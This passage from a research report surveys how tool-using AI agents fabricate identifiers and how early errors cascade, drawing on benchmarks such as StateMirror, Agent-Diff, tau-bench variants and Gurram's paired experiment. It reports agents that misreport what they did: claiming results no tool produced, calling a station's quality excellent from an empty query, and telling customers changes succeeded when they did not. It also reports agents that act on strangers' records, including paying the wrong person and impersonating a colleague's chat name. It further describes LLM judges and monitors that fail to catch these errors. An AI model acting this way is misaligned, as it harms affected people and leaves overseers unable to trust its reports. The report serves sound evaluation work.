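Progress has been slower in a related task, naming the software packages that a program needs. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in an earlier study, invented 3.59% in 2024. The newer group included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but none of today's strongest models.

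### Which errors stay hidden?

*StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents and found at least one hallucinated tool call in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. This is only a partial test of whether agents recover easily from wrong tool names, because the count also includes calls based on false assumptions about the files and software on the machine.

Many agents therefore recovered. But the same figures imply that agents solved about 14% of the problems in runs with a hallucinated call, compared with about 23% in runs without one. Difficult problems could cause both the bad calls and the failures, but they probably don't explain the whole gap, because it also appears among problems that agents solved in some runs and failed in others.

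A call with a wrong name can also run without an error. In the catalogue search that Dip and colleagues describe, the service ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count that was far too high. When a harness merges tool lists from several servers, a name that is wrong for one server may belong to a real tool on another, and the harness will run that tool. If an attacker has published a package under a name that models tend to invent, an agent that tries to install it will succeed.

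Skipped steps often produce a visible error. The simulated phone returned a connection error, and the travel tools rejected calls with missing inputs. The software checked for these mistakes, but the shop's payment tool had no check to stop the agent from refunding the same order twice. Such a check would have returned an error before any money moved.

Where no such check exists, the omission may not show in the agent's own account. Microsoft built its ThinkingBox benchmark to catch such failures. In Microsoft's example, an agent handling a hotel booking confirms a guest's special request but leaves the request field empty. The conversation looks successful, and the mistake is discovered only at check-in.

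## Why do models fabricate identifiers, and what do later calls do with them?

Many tools reject a call that leaves out a record's identifier, and an agent that doesn't know the identifier can make one up. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes a case from the development of a factory-analysis system at Siemens. The factory was a simulation, and the agent ran on Qwen3-32B. A user asked for "non-conformance trends" at the bonding station, meaning the record of failed inspections there. The run went like this:

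1. The agent called an analysis tool that accepted any text as a station identifier, and supplied "BOND-1".
2. The tool searched the database for failures at station BOND-1.
3. The production line had six stations, S1 to S6, and the bonding station was S4. Nothing matched BOND-1, so the database returned zero rows and no error.
4. The agent took the empty result to mean that there had been no failures, and reported that quality at the bonding station was excellent.

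In fact, that station had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on the line that week.

The original error is the identifier in the first step. The database worked correctly, and it would have returned the same zero rows for a real station with a perfect record, so the agent could not tell from the result whether the identifier was wrong or the station's record was perfect.

Chethan's account is not fully consistent, because the agent reports no failures but also cites excessive curing temperatures and presents a chart of failure modes. The agent may have invented those details too, or the account may combine two different answers.

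If the same agent then planned next week's inspections, its written finding that the bonding station was excellent might lead it to move inspectors elsewhere. The scheduling call could use the correct identifier, S4, and still be wrong, because the agent's conclusion about the station would be wrong. An engineer who checked the call's arguments would find no error in them.

### The Siemens experiment

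Chethan then measured how often the model invented identifiers. He wrote 12 questions, one per tool, for each of six simulated businesses with 30 days of data apiece. The questions were phrased as a user would ask them, with "bonding station" instead of "S4". The model answered all 72 both with tools that accepted any text as an identifier and with tools that made it choose from a list of the real ones.

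With free text, the model fabricated the identifier in 31 of 72 calls, or 43%. With the lists, it fabricated none.

| Simulated business | Fabricated, of 12 calls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 5 | BOND-1, CNC-BAY-A |
| Pharmaceuticals | 6 | TABLET-PRESS-1, COATING-LINE |
| Automotive | 5 | CASTING-1, HEAT-TREAT-A |
| Electronics | 5 | SMT-LINE-1, REFLOW-OVEN |
| Food and drink | 6 | FILLER-1, BOTTLING-LINE |
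| Warehousing | 4 | PICK-ZONE-A, SORTER-1 |

The rates also varied by type of tool, from 25% for tools that track engineering changes to 50% for those that deal with quality or materials. These groups are small. Three of the 12 calls to engineering-change tools contained a fabricated identifier, so one more or one fewer would have changed that rate by about eight percentage points.

The paper's counts for the free-text condition are inconsistent. Its results table divides the 72 calls into 31 fabricated identifiers, 27 empty results from valid queries and 14 correct results. The text, however, counts the 27 empty results among the 31 fabrications and attributes the other four to database errors. It also says that only 14 calls used an identifier that matched the database, which would put the rate of wrong identifiers at 81% (58 of 72). The reported 43% (31 of 72) is best read as a rough figure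 for this one model, and Chethan warns against applying it to others.

The 0% is more reliable, but the design guarantees it, because the software rejects any identifier that isn't on the list. A model could still choose S3 when the user means S4, although Chethan reports that all 72 calls in this condition returned correct results.

Five of the six businesses had only six stations, and the sixth had 14, while a real plant can have thousands of machines. Chethan also compared the full system only with no restriction. That system attaches information to each identifier, such as a station's possible faults, but Chethan expects that a plain list of identifiers would remove most of the fabrications. Showing the model some valid identifiers in its prompt might also have helped, but the experiment didn't test that. Chethan works for Siemens, which sells factory software.

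### A required field with no known value

The most direct cause of fabrication is a required argument whose value the agent doesn't have. The agent could look the value up, ask the user, or stop. It can also generate a plausible value, which fills in the missing argument and lets the run continue.

On NoisyToolBench, a 2024 benchmark built from unclear user requests, models tended to invent missing values when they should have asked for them, according to a summary by Albayaydh and colleagues. The proposed explanation is that models are trained to predict the next piece of text, and a plausible value is more likely to follow a half-written call than a question to the user is. This fits the behaviour but can't be the whole explanation, because models trained in the same basic way differ widely in how often they make such errors.

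The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) adds that an agent may fabricate a value while wrongly treating the call as valid. Such an agent has no reason to warn the user. The models that Xiong and colleagues tested also often filled in missing values incorrectly.

Missing information probably explains much of the Siemens result. In the free-text condition, the model had to turn "bonding station" into S4 with no obvious place to look up the identifier. The twelve tools produced reports on topics such as cycle times and equipment downtime, and judging by their names, none was a directory of stations.

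### Identifiers that follow a pattern

Models are more likely to invent identifiers that look easy to guess. "BOND-1" is a sensible name for a bonding station, and a model will have seen many machine names like it in its training data. The guess fails only because this factory numbered its stations by their position on the line.

Guessed identifiers are sometimes valid. Of the 14 identifiers in Chethan's free-text condition that matched the database, three were right for a different business. This can happen when two businesses use the same code. Station code S4, for example, means bonding in the simulated aerospace factory and tablet compression in the pharmaceutical one. When a guess succeeds, the log shows a valid identifier and a successful call, just as it would if the agent had looked the value up, so a developer might not learn that the agent guesses until a guess goes wrong.

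A real identifier can fail in much the same way if the agent takes it from the wrong system. In another of Chethan's examples, a temperature sensor is called TT-4201 in the engineers' records, %IW64 in the program that controls the machine, and ReflowZone4 in the production software. An agent that searched the production software for TT-4201 could get an empty result even if it had copied the identifier correctly.

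### Long random strings

An agent can also get an identifier wrong even when the correct one is in its context. Many services label records with UUIDs, strings of 32 hexadecimal digits such as 019befe8-7c7e-7f5e-a498-b0fcc6cf8603. Dexter's company blog post *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026) reports that models occasionally swapped two characters or confused one UUID with another.

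Models process text in chunks called tokens. An ordinary English word takes one or two tokens. Dexter counts about 10 for a UUID, while Hale's *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad* gives 24. The number depends on how the model splits text. If a model gets one token wrong, the whole identifier is wrong, and the model can't infer the right token from the surrounding digits.

Some figures that other writers quote about this problem first appeared in Hale's post. Hale works at Boundary, which makes a programming language for prompts. Hale gave Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, 200 items belonging to 100 classes and asked it to list each class identifier once, with the names and number of its items. Hale ran the test twice with UUIDs, twice with integers, and twice with a program that replaced the UUIDs with integers beforehand and restored them afterwards.

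| Identifiers in the prompt | Errors, run 1 | Errors, run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UUIDs | 29 | 68 |
| Integers | 7 | 5 |
| UUIDs replaced with integers | 5 | 6 |

The count combines misspelled identifiers, dropped identifiers and wrong totals, so it doesn't show how many UUIDs the model miscopied. Most of the extra errors probably come from the UUIDs, because the task was otherwise the same. But each method had only two runs, and one UUID run had more than twice as many errors as the other.

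Task size mattered a great deal. With 100 items in 50 classes, all three methods produced between two and four errors, so the results of the larger test may not apply to an agent that handles three or four UUIDs at a time. A stronger model helped but did not remove the problem. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's top model in mid-2025, scored 100% with integers and 80% with UUIDs.

None of these tests involved tool calls, but they are relevant to Alexander's assumption that models can reliably copy the handles that replaced sessions in the Model Context Protocol. A short handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3` should be easier to copy than a UUID, but developers choose the format, and some will choose UUIDs.

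### Fabricated parameters in Agent-Diff

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agents wrote short programs that sent requests to these services. In 147 tasks, the prompt left out identifiers the agent needed, so the agent had to search for them. For instance, to tag "the login issue that John Doe recently commented on", the agent must first find that issue's identifier.

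A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read the logs and marked the errors in each run. Its category of "parameter errors" covers invented identifiers, names, dates and web addresses, but also ordinary mistakes such as a wrong data type or a missing field. Pysklo and colleagues report these rates across 3,955 runs:

| Model | Runs with parameter errors | Runs with other hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
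| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.1% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 34.4% | 30.8% |
| Devstral | 34.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 43.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.9% | 48.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.9% | 61.7% |
| All nine | 43.3% | 36.8% |

The overall figure of 43.3% is close to the 43% in the Siemens experiment only by coincidence. Chethan counted calls with fabricated identifiers, whereas Pysklo and colleagues counted whole runs with any kind of parameter error. In their own example, which involved no identifier, GPT-OSS-120B set an issue's priority to "HIGH" where the service required a number, then guessed 3 when the right answer was 2.

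The 43.3% isn't a firm upper limit on fabricated parameters either. In one Slack run, Gemini 3 Flash opened a private conversation and received the channel identifier DUPUX56JRI2, but two steps later it used D01L06A7W3N instead. Pysklo and colleagues give this run as an example of the other category, hallucination, although an invented channel identifier also fits their definition of a parameter error. The two categories evidently overlap, and the judge was one of the nine models under test.

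In that Slack error, the model seems to have generated a new identifier in the right format instead of copying the one it already had. The wrong value shares almost nothing with the right one except a leading D and a length of eleven characters. None of the causes above quite fits this error.

Giving the models the relevant service's documentation reduced the share of runs with hallucinations by 21.2 percentage points and raised the rate of recovery from parameter errors by 21.3 points. Models that ran into trouble often looked up the correct value, and for eight of the nine models, doing so was associated with significantly higher scores. The lookups may not have caused the higher scores, because they may be easier on tasks that are easy anyway. The nine models don't include the strongest available today, so current agents may fabricate parameters less often than those in the table.

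### What happens to a fabricated identifier

A fabricated or miscopied identifier can meet one of three fates, which depend on the tool as much as on the model.

| Fate | Example | Effect on later calls |
|---|---|---|
| It matches nothing, and the tool returns an error | The invented Slack channel | The agent can see the problem and look up the right value |
| It matches nothing, and the tool returns an empty result | BOND-1 | The agent may treat "nothing found" as a fact |
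| It matches someone else's record | Order 48213 in Maria's refund | Later calls read or change that record, and succeed |

Slack returned the error `channel_not_found` for the invented channel. Tools that fetch or change one particular record usually behave this way, because they can't do their job without the record. The error gave the model a warning before its next step, but the Slack run still scored only 20%.

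Search tools more often return an empty result, because zero rows is a normal answer when, for example, a station has had no failures. The same false identifier can therefore cause an error in one tool and an empty list in another. If Chethan's text is right, 27 of the 31 fabrications in the Siemens experiment (87%) ended in empty results, which the agent misread as no data or no problems, and the other four ended in errors. That ratio reflects the tools, which all ran database searches. An agent that mostly fetched single records would probably see more errors.

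### When the identifier belongs to someone else

A fabricated identifier is most dangerous when it matches someone else's record, because the later results look normal. An empty result can also mislead an agent, but it gives the agent no record to change. In Maria's refund, each reply about order 48213 gave the agent another reason to continue, until it paid Jonas Weber. This kind of error can also expose private information, such as a stranger's address, and some of its effects are hard to undo.

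The chance of hitting a real record depends on how a service assigns its identifiers. Suppose a shop has a million customers:

- If it numbers them from 1 to 1,000,000, almost any guess in that range belongs to somebody, and so does almost any number with one wrong digit.
- If it gives each customer a random code of five letters and digits, with capitals counted separately, there are about 916 million possible codes. A wrong code then belongs to another customer about once in 900 times.
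- If it uses random UUIDs, a slip or a guess will practically never match anyone.

Confusing two identifiers in the context differs from fabricating one, because both are real. The tianpan.co blog post *The Account Number Your LLM Could Not Actually Copy* describes a support agent that finds account acct_7H9j3, writes acct_7H9j2 in the refund call, and pays the wrong customer. The post gives no details showing that this really happened. According to the post, a corrupted identifier often still matches a real record, but for codes like these that is likely only if the agent has confused two accounts it has seen or the service has assigned most of the possible codes.

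*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what agents do with a stranger's record. The researchers modified tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a shop's customers. One of its tools finds a customer by name and postcode and returns only the first match. No two customers in the original benchmark shared both, so the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks. They ran these tasks with 13 models, all older than the current top ones.

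| Outcome | No namesake | Tool returns the namesake | Tool returns the right customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changed the namesake's records or used their payment method | – | 23.2% | 0% |
| It did so without ever questioning the account | – | 18.7% | 0% |
| Agent revealed the namesake's data to the user | – | 92.7% | 0% |
| Agent completed the task | 64.7% | 10.2% | 66.6% |

The agents nearly always read the stranger's profile and mistook it for the user's. One agent told the user, "I found your account, Yara," and cancelled one of the stranger's orders. Stronger models gave little protection. Zhao and colleagues tested two of the newest models on 40 of the tasks, and these models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

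A second experiment suggests why. Agents received requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, when two reservations matched the name. If the search returned only one and gave no sign of the other, 36 older models cancelled in 79% of runs, almost exactly as often as when only one existed. The rate fell to 54% when the result included a count of two matches, and to 20% when it listed both. Three of the newest Claude and GPT models cancelled in 93 to 100% of runs when the result gave no sign of the second reservation, but never when it included a count or a full list.

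Zhao and colleagues also prove that if everything the agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, the agent is equally likely in both cases to act before asking the user a question. Only a question or a change to the tool can let it tell the two cases apart.

The agents in these experiments used real identifiers returned by a search. The results still matter for fabricated identifiers, because a tool that fetches order 48213 returns only that order. The agent gets no count or list that might lead it to check the identifier.

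The stranger in the tau-bench test had the same name as the user, though, which made the mismatch unusually hard to notice. An invented number will usually lead to someone with a different name, so an agent that reads "Jonas Weber" before it pays has a chance to notice the error. In Maria's case the name appeared only after the payment, and some tools never return a name.

Tools that silently return only the first match also seem to be uncommon outside benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues had a language model examine the code of 418 lookup tools and found four clear cases, three of them in benchmarks. The rate of about one in four therefore describes what agents do after they receive a stranger's record, not how often they receive one.

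Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Pysklo and colleagues measured how often an invented identifier matches a real record. The closest evidence is the three identifiers in the Siemens experiment that were correct for a different business. Chethan doesn't describe what those three calls returned, and counts them as correct in the paper's results table.

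## How much does one early error raise the chance of failure?

An agent that fabricates an order number may get an error message and correct the mistake one call later, or it may send a payment to a stranger. The more often early errors end badly, the shorter the jobs people can hand to an agent. Estimates usually start with a simple calculation that assumes each step succeeds or fails independently of the others.

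### When each step fails independently

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, and a single error ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes about 61% of its 50-step runs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same two assumptions to work out how many steps, H, an agent can take before its chance of success falls to s:

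H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 50%, this gives about 14 steps at 95% reliability, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Raising per-step reliability by 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, can therefore make the feasible job about ten times longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the idea to time instead of steps. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task, its success rate halves every time the task grows by a fixed length, the half-life. The agent should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

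Both versions treat every error as fatal, but agents repair some of them. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the chance that the agent repairs it. A step ruins the run only if an error occurs and the agent fails to repair it, which has probability e(1 − r). The chance of success becomes:

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With an error rate of 5%, repairs make a large difference:

| Errors repaired (r) | Success over 20 steps | Success over 50 steps |
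|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 8% |
| 50% | 60% | 28% |
| 80% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 95% | 88% |

If the error rate is 5%, repairing 80% of errors has the same effect as cutting the rate to 1%. The formula does not count the extra steps that repairs take.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made on their own in 1,259 runs of desktop and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%), often within a few steps, which gives some idea of a realistic r. On desktop tasks, the recovery rate ranged from 46% to 66% across Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 recovered from 33% of its errors on web tasks. With an r of 52%, the 20-step agent above would succeed about 61% of the time. The desktop agents worked by mouse and keyboard and could see the screen, so the rate for ordinary tool calls may differ.

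### Why real errors are not independent

While processing Maria's refund, the agent used a made-up order number in its second call. The third call used the same number, so its chance of an error was close to 100%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Independent errors would almost never produce such a sequence.

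When errors cluster like this, multiplying the average success rate across steps can also make an agent look less reliable than it is, while hiding how badly its worst runs go. Suppose an agent's runs are 20 steps long and 5% of all steps are wrong. If the errors are independent, 36% of runs contain no error. If they all fall in the same few runs, so that one run in 20 is wrong from start to finish, 95% contain no error.

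Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to tell whether the risk changes during a run. Ord has since dropped the constant half-life and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce this pattern. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk per step on 50 easy tasks and a 10% risk per step on 50 hard ones. The overall failure rate starts at 5.5% per step. After 20 steps most of the hard tasks have failed, and the rate among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%, although no individual task has become safer. Telling the two explanations apart requires repeated runs of the same tasks.

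The effect of a single error is easier to isolate, because a researcher can run the same task twice and plant an error in one of the runs.

### Gurram's paired experiment

Gurram (2026) tested this with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. In the altered run, a program intercepted the model's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value. An agent that asked about London might get the weather in Manchester. Other changes substituted a different patient's identifier, moved a date by 180 days, swapped in a related drug or named an event that didn't exist. The agent couldn't refuse the change and could only notice that the result looked wrong and make the call again.

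Gurram's scoring program worked out the correct tool results for each task and checked whether the agent called the right tools, whether those calls ran with the right arguments, whether they left the right records behind, and whether the values in the answer came from the correct results.

The experiment produced 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models. The planted error raised the share of wrong runs from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). In 516 pairs, the agent solved the task without the planted error, and in 286 of these (55%) it failed with the altered argument. In another 47 pairs, only the undisturbed run failed, so chance variation between runs explains some of the differences.

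In many pairs the planted error had little chance to do damage, because the agent made no calls or the tools rejected them. Gurram therefore also looked at the 376 pairs in which the altered run made at least one call and the tools accepted every call. In this group the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0% (44.7 points). Of the 277 tasks solved without the planted error, 186 (67%) failed with it, which implies a repair rate r of only about a third. This larger effect is less secure as a causal estimate, because the pairs were selected by what happened in the altered run.

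The 286 runs that went from right to wrong ended as follows:

| What happened in the altered run | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never made the call with the right argument | 157 |
| It left out a required call | 48 |
| It refused the task | 39 |
| It claimed a result that no tool call had produced | 27 |
| It made the right calls but gave wrong values in its answer | 9 |
| All its calls were invalid, and it claimed nothing | 6 |

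In 152 of the 157 runs in the first row, the model's own argument had been correct, so the planted error caused the failure. In 135 of the 157, the answer also contained values that the correct result didn't support. The other 22 failed only because the scoring program required a correct call. Counting them as successes would still leave an increase of 20 points.

The refusals are milder than the other outcomes. In some of them, the agent may have noticed that something was wrong and stopped. In most of the other runs, the user would have received a confident answer about the wrong city or patient. Format checks can't catch this kind of error because the argument is valid, and a rule-based monitor that Gurram tested flagged runs with the error no more often than undisturbed runs.

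### Two models that seemed immune

The average of 22 points conceals two very different groups of models.

| Model | Wrong without the planted error | Wrong with it | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.1% | 89.1% | 36.0 |
| o3-mini | 22.9% | 57.1% | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.3% | 75.4% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 62.3% | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.7% | 58.3% | 24.6 |
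| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | 69.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.9% | 95.4% | 0.6 |

The planted error had little effect on Gemini-2.0-Flash because the model rarely executed a tool call that could spread it. In 165 of its 175 altered runs, it executed no call. It tended to write a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. GPT-4o-mini also executed no call in 95 of its 175 altered runs, and in 79 it wrote at least one call that the tools rejected.

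Some of the failures came from the harness, which gave the models the names and descriptions of the tools but not the arguments they take. When Gurram supplied these, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on undisturbed tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The size of the effect therefore depends on this setup as well as on the models. All seven models are well behind today's strongest. Gurram also tested only one altered argument, always in the first call.

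### Why the judges saw almost nothing

Many benchmarks use language models as judges. Gurram had three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, score the same 1,085 pairs by majority vote. In these scores, the planted error raised the error rate by 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The three judges compared each answer with a reference text from the benchmark, but those texts described the task instead of giving the solution. One was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and a judge with only that text can't tell whether the temperature in an answer came from the right call, or from any call at all. The judges marked 67.2% of the undisturbed runs wrong and 69.7% of the runs with a planted fault. Because they rejected most answers either way, they had little room to register a difference. For DeepSeek-V3, they marked fewer runs wrong with the fault than without it.

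Automatic scoring based on matching words from the reference text did even worse, detecting 3.2 points fewer errors in the altered runs. An answer about the wrong city can still share words with the task description.

Human readers had the same difficulty. Three people labelled 100 runs using these reference texts and mostly agreed with one another. Gurram's scoring program gave a different verdict from the majority on 18 of the runs it could check. The correct tool results supported the program's verdict in 16 of those cases and the majority's in none; the other two were ambiguous.

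In earlier versions of the paper, Gurram estimated the probability that a wrong argument propagates at about 0.62. Gurram withdrew the estimate after rereading the scoring code, which had mixed up the planted errors with the models' own malformed calls. In many of the runs used for the estimate, the planted value had never reached a tool.

### Errors that lead to new errors

An early error may also make an agent more likely to err later, even in steps that don't depend on that error. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task without tools. The model receives a list that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running total.

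Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The models failed more often when the history contained more errors. An answer counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore reflects new errors, on top of any that the model inherited.

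The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they also became less accurate as the history filled with errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models continue the pattern in the history because their training rewards likely continuations.

By contrast, the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards success at a task more than continuing a text, or because the setup removes their earlier reasoning, so they treat each turn afresh.

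The size of this effect in working agents is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read labelled failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that the agent appeared to keep repeating earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of those from GAIA, 33% from WebShop and 48% from ALFWorld. But an agent can repeat a mistake simply because it is stuck, so repetition alone doesn't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

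Later experiments support the basic finding, but most used simple tasks. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 42% when the context contained one earlier mistake and by 24 to 62% when it contained five. The models' wrong answers often repeated a mistake already in the context.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning and had it number a series of records. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. When each later message stated the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

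Giving each step a fresh context can avoid the problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a puzzle about moving disks between pegs so that each agent makes only one move. The error rate per move stayed stable as the puzzle grew. This works because each move requires only the current position of the disks. An agent handling a refund also needs to know what it has already paid, so its context must include earlier payments.

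It might seem sensible to go through an agent's history and replace its mistakes with correct steps. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are newer than the models above though not the strongest available. They took 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, and had one of the two models take over. They scored how many of the next few values were correct at the end:

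| What the history contained | Correct values |
|---|---|
| The error, unchanged | 50% |
| The error, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The error, plus a note that pointed it out and gave the right value | 66% |
| A false entry showing that the agent had saved the right value | 44% |

The false entry made the results worse, even though the history looked better, because the wrong value was still in the system. The truthful note helped largely because it supplied the right value, which an agent in real use may not have. This result is consistent with that of Sinha and colleagues, because their task had no outside system and deleting an error from a running total removes it completely. If an agent has paid the wrong person, deleting the payment from the log doesn't return the money.

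### Agents that recover from most errors

Some agents succeed despite many errors. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave agents a command line and let them write their own requests to business software. While ordering an iPad, one agent sent a badly quoted request and then received 404 errors for addresses that didn't exist. It saved the request to a file, tried other addresses and completed the order.

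Bechard and colleagues analysed 330 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform for managing a company's IT requests. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and completed 73.6% of the tasks. Web requests to the platform made up 97.3% of its tool calls. API errors and command-line errors each made up a similar share of the calls in successful and failed tasks. If each of these errors had a good chance of ruining the run, the failed tasks should have contained noticeably more of them.

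The comparison has limits. The tasks were simple, and most needed only a few requests to one system. Some failed tasks ended after almost no calls, and a few seemed to get stuck in loops of more than 30 calls. The pattern also differs in coding agents, where *StateMirror* found hallucinated tool calls in a larger share of failed runs than of successful ones.

These results still seem hard to reconcile with Gurram's 44.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is stronger than any of the seven models in Gurram's experiment, which may explain part of the difference, but the kind of error probably matters more.

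### Errors with and without a message

The errors that Bechard and colleagues counted came with a message. An agent that receives a 404 can see that the step failed, and it gets no false value to use in the next call. Gurram's altered calls, by contrast, returned ordinary results for the wrong city or patient.

The same agent failed every task in one group of ServiceNow tasks, where it received no error message. These tasks required an administrator to act as another user. The agent found what looked like the right address and received a success code, but the switch to the other user never took effect because it depended on data stored in the browser.

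Pakhomov and colleagues tested the effect of the tool's reply directly. They stopped agents in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, just after a database change. They undid the change in some copies and kept it in others, and separately set the tool's reply to report success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over.

| State of the database | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
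|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% of tasks completed | 45% |
| Change in place | 49% | 38% |

When the change was missing, results were 17 points lower after a false report of success than after an honest report of failure. Both groups started from the same database, so this is strong evidence that a silent error does more harm than a visible one. However, the failure message also included the fact that no data had changed, which may explain some of the difference.

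False reports of failure also did harm. In tasks where the change had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after such a report, compared with 4% after a true report of success. In a shop's system, a duplicate record could mean that a customer is refunded twice.

### Did the agent ever see the truth?

An agent that passes on a planted error may have ignored evidence against it or never received any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by identifying, for each planted error, what evidence would disprove it and when the agent first uses the false fact. That evidence can reach the agent before the first use, after it, or not at all.

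The experiment used 1,191 runs of tau-bench's shop and airline tasks, each with a planted error. Every case had to give the agent a normal way to discover the truth in time. The five models were DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, none of which is among the strongest today.

In one type of case, the agent tries to change a flight reservation and the tool returns a success message, but the reservation stays the same. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. In 101 of the 141 such runs in the main set, the agent relied on the false message, usually by telling the customer that the flight had changed.

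He and colleagues' counts divide these runs as follows:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before it first used the report | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

Only 17 of the 101 runs that relied on the false report had seen the evidence against it in time, so the overall rate of 72% does not show that agents usually ignore such evidence. In the other 84 runs, the false fact did spread to a later step, but these runs don't show how the agent would have handled a contradiction.

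These agents could still have checked the reservation, but the models differed greatly in whether they did. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in its 30 runs and relied on the report every time. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue to read the reservation again, the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 to 115 out of 115.

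Visible evidence of an error doesn't always help, either. In another type of case, the planted error changed a trip's return date to one before the outbound flight. Both dates appeared in the same tool result, yet the agents used the false date in all 149 runs. Nothing marked the result as an error, so the agents would have had to compare the dates themselves to notice the problem.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the labelling. The sample excludes runs in which an agent used the evidence and recovered, so the 88% overstates how often agents ignore such evidence.

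Gurram did not record whether the altered runs contained anything that disproved the false result. An agent could notice the error if a reply named Manchester, but not if it gave only a temperature. The 44.7 points therefore measure how often a wrong argument spoiled the outcome, but not how often agents overlooked evidence of the error.

Evidence that arrives late can still change what an agent says. In 26 of the 27 flight cases where the agent saw the evidence only after using the false report, it had stopped endorsing the report by the end of the run. He et al. do not count this as a repair, because an agent can withdraw a claim without changing the reservation.

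## Do agents notice that a tool has failed?

An agent that notices a failed tool call can stop a cascade before it starts. Kraishan found that agents usually react to an explicit error but often miss a plausible wrong value. How an agent responds matters as much as whether it notices the failure. It may reach the right answer another way, admit that it couldn't get one (an honest failure), or state a specific result that no tool output supports (a fabricated answer). A fabricated answer is the worst outcome because neither the user nor the next program to use it has a reason to doubt it.

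### A test with real files and databases

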